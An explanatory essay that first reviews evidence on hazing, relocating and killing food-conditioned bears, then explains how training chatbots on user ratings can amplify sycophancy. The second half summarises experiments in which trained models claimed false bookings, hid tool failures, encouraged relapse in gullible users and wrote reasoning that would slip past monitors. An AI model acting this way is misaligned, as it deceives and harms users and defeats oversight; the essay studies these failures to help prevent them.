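Managers often try to make being near people unpleasant for bears. They call this hazing or, when they repeat it to teach a lasting lesson, aversive conditioning. In Sequoia National Park in California, staff shouted at bears, chased them, threw rocks at them, and used slingshots, pepper spray and rubber slugs. *Does Aversive Conditioning Reduce Human–Black Bear Conflict?* (Mazur, 2010) evaluated this treatment on about 150 bears over the summers of 2002 to 2005.

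*Does aversive conditioning reduce human-black bear conflict?*, Littlewood's summary of the research, reports that 36 bears that had become food-conditioned or habituated received 729 of the 1,050 treatments. Seven of them had become so only in the last year, too late to judge the result. Of the other 29 bears, 17 stopped the unwanted behaviour, six needed continual treatment, and staff killed or relocated six for safety reasons. Some of the 17 might have stopped without treatment, and the totals don't show how many.

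Hazing food-conditioned bears worked best when staff began soon after the animal had obtained human food. Hazing also kept bears that were not yet food-conditioned from becoming so. It worked less well on yearlings than on adults. Newswise's *The science of scaring a 300-pound black bear in a national park* reports that one yearling that visitors had fed as a cub became aggressive and kept approaching people until staff killed it.

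A trial in New Hampshire had much worse results. *Evaluation of Two Methods of Aversive Conditioning on Nuisance Activity Levels* (Comeau, 2013) reports on eight bears that were raiding dumpsters, bird feeders and household rubbish. Researchers shot four of them with rubber buckshot, on 4 to 16 occasions each, and had trained hounds chase the other four twice each. Every bear came back, on average about 7 hours after buckshot and about 22 hours after hounds. One young male received 16 buckshot treatments and typically moved on to another source of food nearby.

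Hounds may not be the better deterrent, because the two groups of bears differed from the start. The buckshot group consisted of young males in July and August, when wild berries were ripe, whereas three of the four bears in the hound group were mothers with cubs in May and June, when natural food is scarcer. Equipment failures also reduced the sample. Still, the finding that bears returned is consistent with an earlier trial Comeau cites, in which 57 of 62 bears came back after treatment with a mixture of pepper spray, rubber projectiles, noise and dogs.

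Because the researchers could not be there for every raid, New Hampshire's bears were often rewarded with food from the dumpsters and feeders and only occasionally punished. Early treatment may partly explain Sequoia's better results, but the two studies also measured success differently. Comeau counted a bear's return to a neighbourhood as a failure, even if it came to eat wild berries, whereas Mazur counted whether bears abandoned the unwanted behaviour.

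Punishment may also affect fear more than appetite. *Applications of learning theory to human-bear conflict* (Homstol, 2011) compared black bears given three to five days of aversive conditioning with untreated bears in Whistler, a Canadian mountain resort. The treated bears became warier of people, while the untreated ones became more habituated. But the treated bears used developed areas just as much, and by day they were closer to buildings than before.

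Signor tried to put bears off the food through conditioned taste aversion, in which an animal that falls ill after eating something may avoid that flavour in future. Signor mixed thiabendazole, a drug meant to cause this illness, into peppermint-scented baked goods and gave them to three captive bears. The bears did not develop an aversion and ate all the food in most trials. In the mountains, adding the drug and a camphor flavour to the bait at half of 24 sites did not significantly reduce visits or the amount eaten. New bears may have kept arriving, and bears that had already eaten untreated food at a site may have been reluctant to stop checking it. Removing the food worked in the same mountains a year later.

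### Moving and killing bears

Relocating a bear takes it away from the food but doesn't undo its conditioning. Glacier National Park in Montana therefore does not relocate food-conditioned bears, citing human safety. The National Park Service's *Two Black Bears Involved in Separate Food Related Conflicts* (2025) describes a young female black bear that state officers caught in Kalispell in 2022 and released south of Marias Pass. By 2024 she had appeared at West Glacier, inside the park. In June 2025 she repeatedly tried to get into vehicles and buildings and eventually succeeded, so staff killed her.

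One bear's case doesn't show how often relocation fails. Hopkins says that relocated problem bears eventually return and keep seeking human food until someone kills them. Johnson also doubts the value of relocation, because if many bears leave town on their own when wild foods such as acorns recover, moving them may add little.

Killing a bear stops that bear, but is less certain to reduce conflict in the area. After the food shortage of 2012, the number of female bears around Durango fell from 200 to 82. Yet rubbish incidents during the six-year experiment peaked in 2015, at 231. Johnson told The Wildlife Society that there was no great evidence that increased hunting reduces conflict, which seems to rise when food is scarce even if hunters have reduced the population.

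This is evidence against a general cull, such as Romania's larger hunting quota, more than against killing a particular bear known to cause trouble. A general cull also kills bears that never touched a bin, while a park that kills the one bear entering tents removes a known source of trouble. But if people leave the food where it was, another bear can learn the same habit.

### Whether a fed bear is a dead bear

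Park staff often warn visitors that "a fed bear is a dead bear". The National Park Service's *Aggressive Food-Conditioned Grizzly Euthanized in GNP* (2023) says the phrase may be a cliché but is true more often than not.

The evidence for the saying "a fed bear is a dead bear" is mixed. In Sequoia, staff killed or relocated only six of the 29 food-conditioned bears during the study. In New Hampshire, 17 of the 22 bears studied had died by the end of 2011, but park managers caused none of those deaths. Hunters shot 14 of the bears, homeowners killed two and a vehicle hit one. Hunters there take 8 to 10% of the state's bears each year, which over five autumns would come to about 40% at most, but they took 64% of these bears. Going after human food may have made the bears easier to shoot, although most were males, which hunters may take more often anyway. The saying also partly reflects policy,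 because where the rules call for staff to kill food-conditioned bears, feeding a bear does tend to lead to its death.

Managers have a serious argument for such rules. Twelve of the 29 bears in Sequoia did not stop, and a ranger cannot be sure whether a new offender will stop. If the ranger guesses wrong, a visitor may die. The behaviour can also worsen quickly. On 27 June 2023 a grizzly took food from a picnic table at a Glacier campground. Staff closed the campground to tents, drove the bear out twice and tracked it by radio. On 18 July it charged a family picnicking on a lake shore, and two days later staff killed it. Relocating such a bear would pass the danger on to other people. A mother that stays may raise her cubs on human food, and in Mazur and Seher's research most cubs raised this way went on eating it.

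Glacier's staff also do not kill a bear as soon as it gets human food. When a mother bear with a young cub got food from an unattended backpack in June 2025, they first tried to discourage her. The park has about 300 grizzlies, and the one staff killed in 2023 was the first food-conditioned grizzly they had killed since 2009. Glacier has recorded seven bear attacks in 25 years, none of them fatal, according to the Daily Inter Lake. That could be because the danger is small or because the policy has kept it small, and the total alone is not enough to tell which.

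The Get Bear Smart Society, which campaigns for people to live alongside bears, objects that people lure bears into towns with food and then kill them "for accepting an easy meal". It wants communities to set clear rules and to punish a bear, without harming it, every time it breaks one. The moral objection is strong, because the people who left the food out seldom suffer the consequences, but the practical case for the society's method is weaker. The society credits the method with large falls in conflict in Yosemite, Whistler and two other places, but Yosemite was locking up its food at the same time, and the New Hampshire researchers, who set out to treat bears during their raids, could not manage it every time.

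Even so, food-conditioned animals do not always have to be killed or removed. Seventeen bears in Sequoia stopped seeking human food, as did bears around Durango when wild food returned. One of the tourist-fed elephants in India's Sigur region also went back to natural foraging with managers' help, but a single case shows only that recovery is possible. Nobody has shown that every persistent animal can recover, and some bears continued despite every measure staff tried.

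For the animals in between, the decision depends largely on money and on how much risk people will accept. Six of Sequoia's bears never gave up the behaviour, but staff kept them in the park by treating them repeatedly. That takes people who can respond day after day, and Yellowstone's staff recorded 89 hazing incidents in 2025. Prevention is expensive too. Congress provided more than $8 million after 1999 to reduce conflict in Yosemite, where bears had injured nearly 50 people over two decades, according to UC San Diego (2015). A small town without that money or staff may have to kill a bear that a well-funded park could keep alive.

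## Why training on ratings can favour unwanted behaviour

Users can teach a chatbot bad habits even though its developer chooses the rewards, because training can turn a slight preference that many users share into a large change in behaviour.

### From a slight preference to a large change

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Let π(y | x) be the probability that a chatbot gives response y to prompt x, and let r(x, y) be the average rating that users would give that response. A developer who cared only about ratings would train the chatbot to maximise its expected rating:

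expected rating = sum over all y of π(y | x) × r(x, y)

Each response counts in proportion to how often the chatbot gives it. The chatbot would do best by always giving the top-rated response, even if users preferred it only slightly. It would then repeat itself and exploit any error in the ratings, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, π₀:

objective = expected rating − β × drift

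Drift is the KL divergence, the average of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the trained model's responses. It is zero if training has changed nothing. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The result is easiest to see with two kinds of response. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a business plan, and it replies with either flattery or candour. Let p₀ be the share of flattering replies before training and p the share afterwards, and let the gap be flattery's score minus candour's. Each small increase in p raises the expected score in proportion to the gap. It also raises the penalty, in proportion to β × [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))]. The objective is highest where the two effects balance, which gives:

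p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × exp(gap / β)

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of flattery, and exp(z) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Training therefore multiplies the starting odds by exp(gap / β). When there are more than two possible responses, the same rule holds for the odds between any two of them.

In practice the score combines several signals. Take an invented case in which flattery starts at 10% of answers, so its odds are 1 to 9. It scores 0.5 lower than candour on a quality signal and 1.0 higher on user ratings, and β is 0.02. If the developer gives quality a weight of 0.7 and ratings a weight of 0.3, the net gap is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 1.0 = −0.05. Dividing by 0.02 gives −2.5, and exp(−2.5) is about 0.08, so flattery becomes rare. The table shows what happens if the developer lowers only the weight on quality:

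| Quality weight | Rating weight | Net gap | Starting odds multiplied by | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.050 | 0.08 | 0.9% |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | +0.025 | 3.49 | 28% |

Users like flattery equally in all three rows, but it becomes common only when the signal opposing it weakens. OpenAI gave roughly this explanation for its sycophantic update of April 2025. The figures are illustrative, and the jump is large partly because β is small. With β at 0.2, flattery in the last row would rise from 10% to about 11%.

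The formula also implies that this kind of training can spread only behaviour that the original model already shows at least occasionally, because multiplying starting odds of zero gives zero.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same result to study agreement with users' false beliefs. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and their β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) They prove that light training on a prompt increases this agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under heavier training, comparing averages can give the wrong prediction, because a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores may have more influence than the average.

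They then measured the gap in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong guess to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher on most prompts. The researchers also generated several answers to a prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the gap predicted, generating more answers made agreement more common on the prompts where it scored higher on average and less common on the others.

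The theory assumes unlimited rating data and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training falls short of both, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size. The formula also suggests subtracting just enough from the score of agreeing answers to cancel the gap. In the last row of the table, a deduction of 0.025 would hold flattery at 10%. To apply the deduction, a developer would need a reliable way to detect when an answer agrees with a false belief.

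### Why casual ratings mislead

Few users rate the responses they get. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for programmers, found thumbs ratings on about 0.6% of exchanges and in 2% of conversations. The users who do rate may not be typical. A survey in *Constraining Participation* (2024) suggests that ChatGPT's feedback buttons appeal more to frequent users and to people who know about AI. Ratings can also be concentrated in certain topics. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot got a heart emoji, and that the hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing.

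Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) explain in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that the average rating measures quality only among rated answers, because whether someone rates an answer depends partly on how good it was. They simulated users who rated selectively and found that the plain average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A correction reduced the error to 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough outside knowledge of how often thumbs-ups arrive and how heavily thumbs-downs outnumber them. A few ratings alone are not enough to tell a bad system from a good one whose dissatisfied users complain more.

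Training depends on the differences between responses' scores, so an error that shifted every score equally would have no effect. Ratings can favour an unwanted behaviour when people who like it rate it more often than people who don't. Suppose 1,000 people get a flattering answer, and 400 of them like it while 600 dislike it. If 2% of the first group and 0.5% of the second leave a rating, the developer gets eight thumbs-ups and three thumbs-downs for an answer that most people disliked. Collecting more ratings in the same way would reduce random error but would not correct this bias.

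Casual raters also judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, since a person who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent rater might not hold that belief. They have not tested the conjecture, and they note that independent raters may also favour answers that agree with the user because they sound supportive.

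Even a perfectly representative sample would leave out harm that users had not yet noticed. The objective contains only the score, so a consequence that does not affect the score does not influence training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that the score may miss harm because the harm comes after the rating or because users do not see everything that the chatbot has done.

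*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes an experiment in which small language models served simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and trained each night on conversations that ended in clear approval. The customers could not see the company's database, so they often thanked the model for work it had not done. One asked it to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it, although it had not completed the task. A separate program classified the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it chose for training were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Misplaced thanks do not account for the whole fall, because the rate also fell, to 13%, in copies trained only on real successes.

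*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in real users' ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Users gave above-average approval to conversations that could distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Approval was also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where they appeared to have acted against their own values, and users often expressed regret in those conversations. This suggests that ratings can reflect harm if the user recognises it before rating. But the researchers could not tell how the same users would have rated a better reply.

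Some answers harm people who never get to rate them. In conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the chatbot called users' partners "toxic" or "abusive" and told users to end the relationship. The user could approve of that advice, but the partner had no say. Ratings can also harm other users. A person who rewards flattery enjoys the compliment, but everyone who uses the next version gets a less honest chatbot. Economists call this an externality. Similarly, a visitor who gives a deer a biscuit in Phoenix Park is mostly unaffected if the deer later harasses someone else.

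### When a chatbot changes what its users want

The formula above treats users' tastes as fixed. But someone who gets months of flattery may become less willing to accept criticism, and their later ratings would then favour flattery even more.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) allows for this by extending the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. In the standard model, a system in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). In the extended version, the reward also depends on θ, which represents everything about a person that affects their judgement, such as beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ.

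Their example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. At first Bob would rate being shown one at −100, but once converted he rates each one at +100. The first step loses 100 points and the next two gain 200, so a system that maximises Bob's total score over three or more steps does best by converting him. This is true even if the system has no intention of manipulating him.

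Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences could keep him a conspiracy theorist if he already was one when the developer recorded them, even if he later began to change his mind. Judging by his final preferences leaves the system free to shape them. Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule that accepts only behaviour that every possible version of the person would score at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. They compare eight objectives, and each one either allows harmful influence or forbids too much.

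Making a system look less far ahead solves only part of the problem. A system that optimises only the next score gains nothing by converting Bob, but it would still choose clickbait, which pleases people at once and loses their trust later. Training on a thumbs-up for a single reply is closer to the clickbait case, because the developer is not rewarding the chatbot for the user's later ratings.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the cautious rule would often recommend doing nothing, which Carroll and colleagues concede. They argue that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so developers should limit that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. One of their proposed limits is on how strongly a person, looking back at the end, would reject what had happened. On its own, this limit would allow Bob's conversion, because the converted Bob approves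 of it. They also propose other limits, including some on manipulation, but a system would have to infer the relevant states of mind from behaviour.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines how much control users have over a system when they decide deliberately whether to engage with something but impulsively how long to stay. Users who plan far enough ahead can steer the system by declining tempting content, though they give up some immediate benefit. The system steers other users towards whatever keeps them engaged longest. A small deliberate signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead users must plan.

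Close personalisation may also make users' preferences harder to change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in its model, in which a user comes to trust and rely more on an assistant that matches them closely, and the assistant's influence then holds them to the preferences it learned earlier.

These results show what could happen under stated assumptions, but not how often it happens to chatbot users. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes a more modest point that is easier to accept. A repeated choice may reflect what a system showed someone earlier, so it does not prove a fixed preference, and the cycle does not always escalate. A developer who sees users reward flattery month after month therefore cannot conclude that those users would have wanted it without earlier exposure to it.

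### How a bear's learning differs from a chatbot's

Unlike a bear's habit, which can fade once the food stops, a chatbot's rewarded habit lasts until someone retrains it. Even retraining may not remove the habit if the developer only leaves out the reward. Suppose the developer starts a new round from the version that flatters 28% of the time, penalises drift from that version, and scores flattery and candour equally. The gap between the scores is then zero, so the multiplier is exp(0) = 1 and flattery stays at 28%. To reduce it, the developer needs a signal that favours candour or a penalty that pulls the model back towards an earlier version.

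A model that keeps training can lose a behaviour for reasons other than extinction. In another of Kongsilp's experiments, a small model learned to buy products in a simulated online shop from the few purchases that users clearly approved. Four of its five copies scored 53 to 60 out of 100 after two weeks but only 9 to 22 by day 60, although at least 90% of their lessons were sound. Kongsilp does not know why, but it was not extinction, because the approvals had not stopped.

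A full stomach makes a bear less interested in food for a while, but nothing in the training formula corresponds to being full, so the millionth thumbs-up can count as much as the first. An update to a chatbot also changes every copy at once, whereas a bear learns from its own meals, can raid only one bin at a time, and passes the habit on slowly, for instance when a mother raises cubs on human food.

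*UPSHIFT* (2026) describes an exception, a method that keeps each user's feedback separate. The method computes an adjustment from a user's past conversations and adds it to the model's internal calculations when that user asks something new. The model's weights stay the same, so one user's preference for praise need not affect anyone else.

The partial reinforcement extinction effect, another well-known finding about animals, is harder to apply to models. Animals often keep up a behaviour longer after the rewards stop if they were rewarded only some of the time. A common explanation is that an animal used to failed attempts takes longer to detect that the food has gone for good. A bear that has found one bin in ten unlocked might therefore keep checking bins longer than one that has always found food.

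The formula does not predict the same persistence in chatbots, even though users rate so few replies. It depends on the average score, so a response that earns 1 point every time should become exactly as common as one that earns 10 points one time in ten.

To demonstrate a parallel, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with steady rewards and the other with occasional ones, until both flattered equally often. They could then continue training both without those rewards and compare how quickly the flattery declined. Kongsilp's experiments did not include this comparison, and skills learned from scarce approvals faded, which hardly suggests unusual persistence. On this evidence, the parallel is only a conjecture.

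### What developers lose by ignoring users

Developers could avoid all these problems by not training on user feedback, but they would lose its benefits. Han and colleagues argue that paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers and their judgements may not match what everyday users care about. Users often know things that paid raters can't, such as whether the suggested code ran or whether a letter suited its recipient. User feedback is also free to the developer, as Williams and colleagues point out, and it can help a chatbot adapt to different people.

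The formula also applies when paid raters and written rules favour long, cautious answers that users find useless. Training will then make such answers more common unless another signal counteracts them, and user ratings may be the only signal that does.

Han and colleagues offer some evidence that reactions reflect more than a passing mood. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of heart reactions on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. A similar rise in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and one in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people may keep returning to a chatbot that doesn't benefit them. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them.

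The case for training on user ratings is stronger in Kongsilp's shop experiments, at least when users know the outcome. In one experiment, the simulated shopper always knew whether the model had bought the right product. After 14 days, copies of the model that trained on the shopper's verdict averaged 42 out of 100, compared with 27 for copies that judged their own work and 14 for copies that did not train. The advantage over self-judgement is uncertain because each group had only four or five copies and scores varied widely. Copies that trained on the true outcome did far better, averaging 63.

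Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and also using verified outcomes where they exist. A developer who followed this advice would train on a programmer's report that the code works, but would give little weight to a thumbs-up for an untried business plan.

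## Experiments that train models on simulated user ratings

According to the training formula, users' ratings can spread an unwanted behaviour. Testing this requires training a model on ratings. With real people that would take many rounds of deployment, and some users might act on harmful advice, so researchers have used other language models to simulate the users. The most detailed of these studies is by Williams and colleagues, who posted it in November 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

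### What the chatbots learned

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chatbot model with about 8 billion weights. They trained separate copies on four kinds of conversation. The ratings in the table are averages on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Conversation | The simulated user | What earned high ratings | Rating before training | Rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
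| Therapy | Struggles with a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft, and wants to give in | Encouragement to give in | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Persuading the user, who then enjoys it | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics | Asks a question that gives away a political view | Strong agreement | 6.8 | 9.6 |

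Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations, so no opening was repeated in training. To simulate user ratings, the researchers told a language model to rate the replies from the user's point of view. This model was usually another copy of Llama, but they used GPT-4o-mini for the advice conversations because Llama played the user unrealistically.

Real users rate only a few replies, and language models were very bad at imitating this. The researchers therefore treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, or ten of each out of 160 conversations, and ignored the rest. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely without needing to compare two replies to the same prompt. The updated chatbot held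 new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

Before training, the chatbot behaved acceptably except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, the trained chatbot told a chef who had survived an overdose that it was fine to take heroin before a food critic's visit. In an advice conversation, it suggested that a transplant patient skip a dose of their anti-rejection drug. The political chatbot came to agree with even the most extreme views.

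In the booking conversations, the chatbot often claimed to have made the booking. At other times it questioned whether the user really wanted to go, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. Ratings nearly tripled even though the booking tool still didn't work.

The size of the change is surprising because, according to the formula, a behaviour that never occurs cannot spread. Repeated rounds of training probably explain it. If a slightly indulgent reply gets a thumbs-up, such replies become normal in the next round, and an even more indulgent reply can then stand out. Through these small steps, the chatbot can reach behaviour that it would almost never have shown at the start.

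Problematic behaviour also increased in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A simpler method, which only trained models to imitate the best-rated conversations, led to similar behaviour, but more slowly and less reliably.

### When only a few users reward harm

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about addiction probably wants encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rated harmful encouragement highly, and the others gave it low ratings. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else properly.

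The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users improved its ratings with both groups by treating them differently. Its average rose from 4.3 to 6.5 with gameable users and slightly, to 7.1, with the others. A copy trained only on gameable users averaged 8.6 with them but 1.4 with the others, who disliked being told to give in. The 2% chatbot gained about half as much with gameable users as this copy did, so it did not exploit them as fully.

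The chatbot could tell the users apart because each conversation began with notes like those an assistant's memory might hold, including the user's age, job, history and character. The notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while those on the others implied independence. In one example, Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife, sends the same message asking for help in two conversations with different notes. The chatbot offers to explore the causes of his anger when the notes describe him as open to feedback about it, but tells him to shout more when they describe him as believing that the chatbot is infallible.

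Training changes how likely the chatbot is to give a particular reply after a particular text, and that text includes the notes. If certain words often come before conversations in which encouragement earns a thumbs-up, the chatbot will become more encouraging after those words, even though nobody programmed it to look for gullible people.

The chatbot could learn to treat gameable users differently even from notes that had nothing to do with gullibility. In a further test, half the users were gameable, and the notes differed only in mentioning red things for gameable users and blue things for the rest. The chatbot learned the distinction even faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. It also learned from differences in the wording of users' first messages, though when these were subtle it struggled to tell the groups apart until it had seen a second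 message. When the first messages were identical and only users' later replies could distinguish the groups, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The researchers tested these subtler cues only when half the users were gameable, so their experiments do not show whether a chatbot could identify a 2% minority who differ from other users only in how they phrase things.

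### When the model cannot tell users apart

In the simulation by Goumas and colleagues, animals that did not distinguish between people applied what they had learned from a few people to everyone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a language model in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They used RLVER, an existing system that trains chatbots to be empathetic by rewarding them when a simulated user's mood improves. About a quarter of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and the chatbot is not told which ones.

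The team set the share of these validation-seekers at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% and trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, on each mix. They then showed each copy 1,000 posts in which Reddit users asked whether they were in the wrong. Reddit readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A separate language model checked whether each reply endorsed the poster, meaning it cleared them without naming any fault.

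Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. After training without validation-seekers, it endorsed 34 to 36%. For every 10-percentage-point increase in validation-seekers' share of the mix, the endorsement rate rose by about 3 points, or about 4 as measured by a second judging model.

The chatbot might have become worse at recognising fault, or it might have recognised fault as well as before and become more lenient. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with two measures from signal detection theory. Let H be the share of blameless posters that the model endorses and F the share of at-fault posters. Let z(s) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share s of the area to its left. Then:

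discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model treats the two groups more differently, and a lower c means that it endorses both more readily. Before training, H was 0.61 and F was 0.34, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from none to half lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by only 0.12. Applying those changes to the pre-training values gives endorsement rates of about 79% for blameless posters and 50% for at-fault ones, so the chatbot still distinguished between the two groups but had become more lenient with both.

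Asking for honesty gave users almost no protection. When at-fault posters asked to be told directly if they were in the wrong, endorsement still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points when they made no such request. Some users' rewards therefore changed the answers that other users got, including those who wanted the opposite.

Zhang and colleagues also reproduced the targeting that Williams and colleagues had found. When they told the chatbot during training what each user wanted, it learned to endorse validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault users who had other goals. The two studies are therefore consistent with a chatbot learning to flatter the people who reward flattery when it has a usable cue to identify them, and flattering everybody a little more when it doesn't. Their results may conflict on which cues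 are usable. Favourite colours were enough to produce targeting in Williams and colleagues' study, but a meaningless tag marking each user's type was not enough in the one run where Zhang and colleagues tried it. That run is weak evidence of a conflict, however, because it differed from the others in how the chatbot earned its reward.

The team tried having another language model rate each whole conversation in place of the user, without knowing what the user privately wanted, but this did not solve the problem either. Endorsement of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty was still 13 points higher when half the users in training were validation-seekers than when none were, compared with 17 points higher under the original reward. The rating model could read the users' pleased or disappointed replies, and probably inferred their preferences from them.

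Some users may also rate dishonestly, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a minority's ratings can change how a model behaves for everyone.

### Which safeguards worked

Williams and colleagues tested whether continuing safety training alongside the user ratings would reduce the harmful behaviour. They added examples from two public datasets of people's judgements about helpful and harmless replies. This had little effect, even when the added examples made up 75% of the training data.

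The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They gave it a simple instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits of the harm scale and the negative examples did not add up when the two were combined.

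In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot kept producing them. The borderline conversations that the filter classified as harmless seem to have been enough to teach the chatbot to encourage users, and it then went further than any example it had trained on. Removing every plainly harmful example therefore may not prevent harmful behaviour if users still rate the more indulgent of the remaining replies higher.

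In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming false success but made it deceive users in a subtler way. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. The booking tool failed. Without the filter, the trained chatbot invented dates and a price. With the filter, it left out the failure, agreed that subtitles can be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film before buying a pass. The filter let such replies through even though its input included the error message and its instructions described hiding errors as deception.

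This is arguably worse than the original lie, because a customer who has been talked out of a trip may never find out that the tool failed, while one with a false booking eventually will.

Standard safety tests were poor at detecting these problems. The next table shows two of the results for the therapy chatbots. The sycophancy score reflects how much a user's stated opinion changes the model's accuracy on quiz questions. The toxicity test has the model complete each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times and counts the sentences that get at least one toxic completion.

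| Version of the chatbot | Sycophancy score | Sentences with a toxic completion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 12% |
| All users gameable | 0.21 | 18% |
| 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 10% |
| Safety examples added | 0.06 | 4% |

The tests showed some change when every user was gameable. But the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original, and the one with added safety examples scored best, although it still encouraged harmful behaviour. A developer who relied on these scores might well release it. The booking chatbot, which had learned to deceive its customers, had the same scores as the untrained model.

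Zhang and colleagues also found that a standard sycophancy test can miss the problem. Their Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original model on the test, but their endorsement of posters who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. The researchers recommend testing models separately on users who are at fault and users who are not, and including users who ask for honesty. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations like those used in training, which only the developer, not an outside evaluator, can readily do.

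Zhang and colleagues also tried to fix the reward by subtracting points for endorsement. The effect varied between training runs. One version of the penalty removed the problem in one run, reduced it in another and did nothing in a third. These results give some reason to doubt that the penalty Shapira and colleagues derived from the training formula would work reliably, though Zhang and colleagues did not test that exact version.

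The amount of safety training the model had beforehand may matter more. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which also used simulated therapy and political sycophancy, concludes that such training can make harmful behaviour more or less likely, depending on how researchers design the conversations and rewards. If so, the same safety training may reduce harmful behaviour in one product and increase it in another.

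Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal manipulation. Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning privately before replying, and the reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. For example, the chatbot reasoned that a restaurant owner addicted to methamphetamine needed the drug to keep his job. Yet when the researchers asked it in general terms whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it said no.

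The model wrote these justifications even though training had never rewarded this kind of written reasoning. They may not reflect how the model arrived at its replies, and the researchers had to press it hard to explain its motives in any depth. Even so, a monitor that searches only for openly malicious reasoning would miss most of these cases.

### Whether one bad habit leads to others

A chatbot that learns to exploit users in one kind of conversation may also do so in others. Williams and colleagues tested this by trying each trained chatbot in the other settings. The chatbot trained on advice conversations consistently lied about bookings. Its average rating in booking conversations was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the untrained model and 8.3 for the chatbot trained on bookings. Training on therapy conversations raised the average rating in political conversations from 6.8 to 9.6, as high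 as training on political conversations did.

Training in one setting carried over unevenly to others. The booking chatbot gained almost nothing in political conversations and did slightly worse in therapy ones, and training on political conversations did not help with bookings. This may be because encouragement and agreement please users in many situations, while a false claim of success is useful only when a task has failed.

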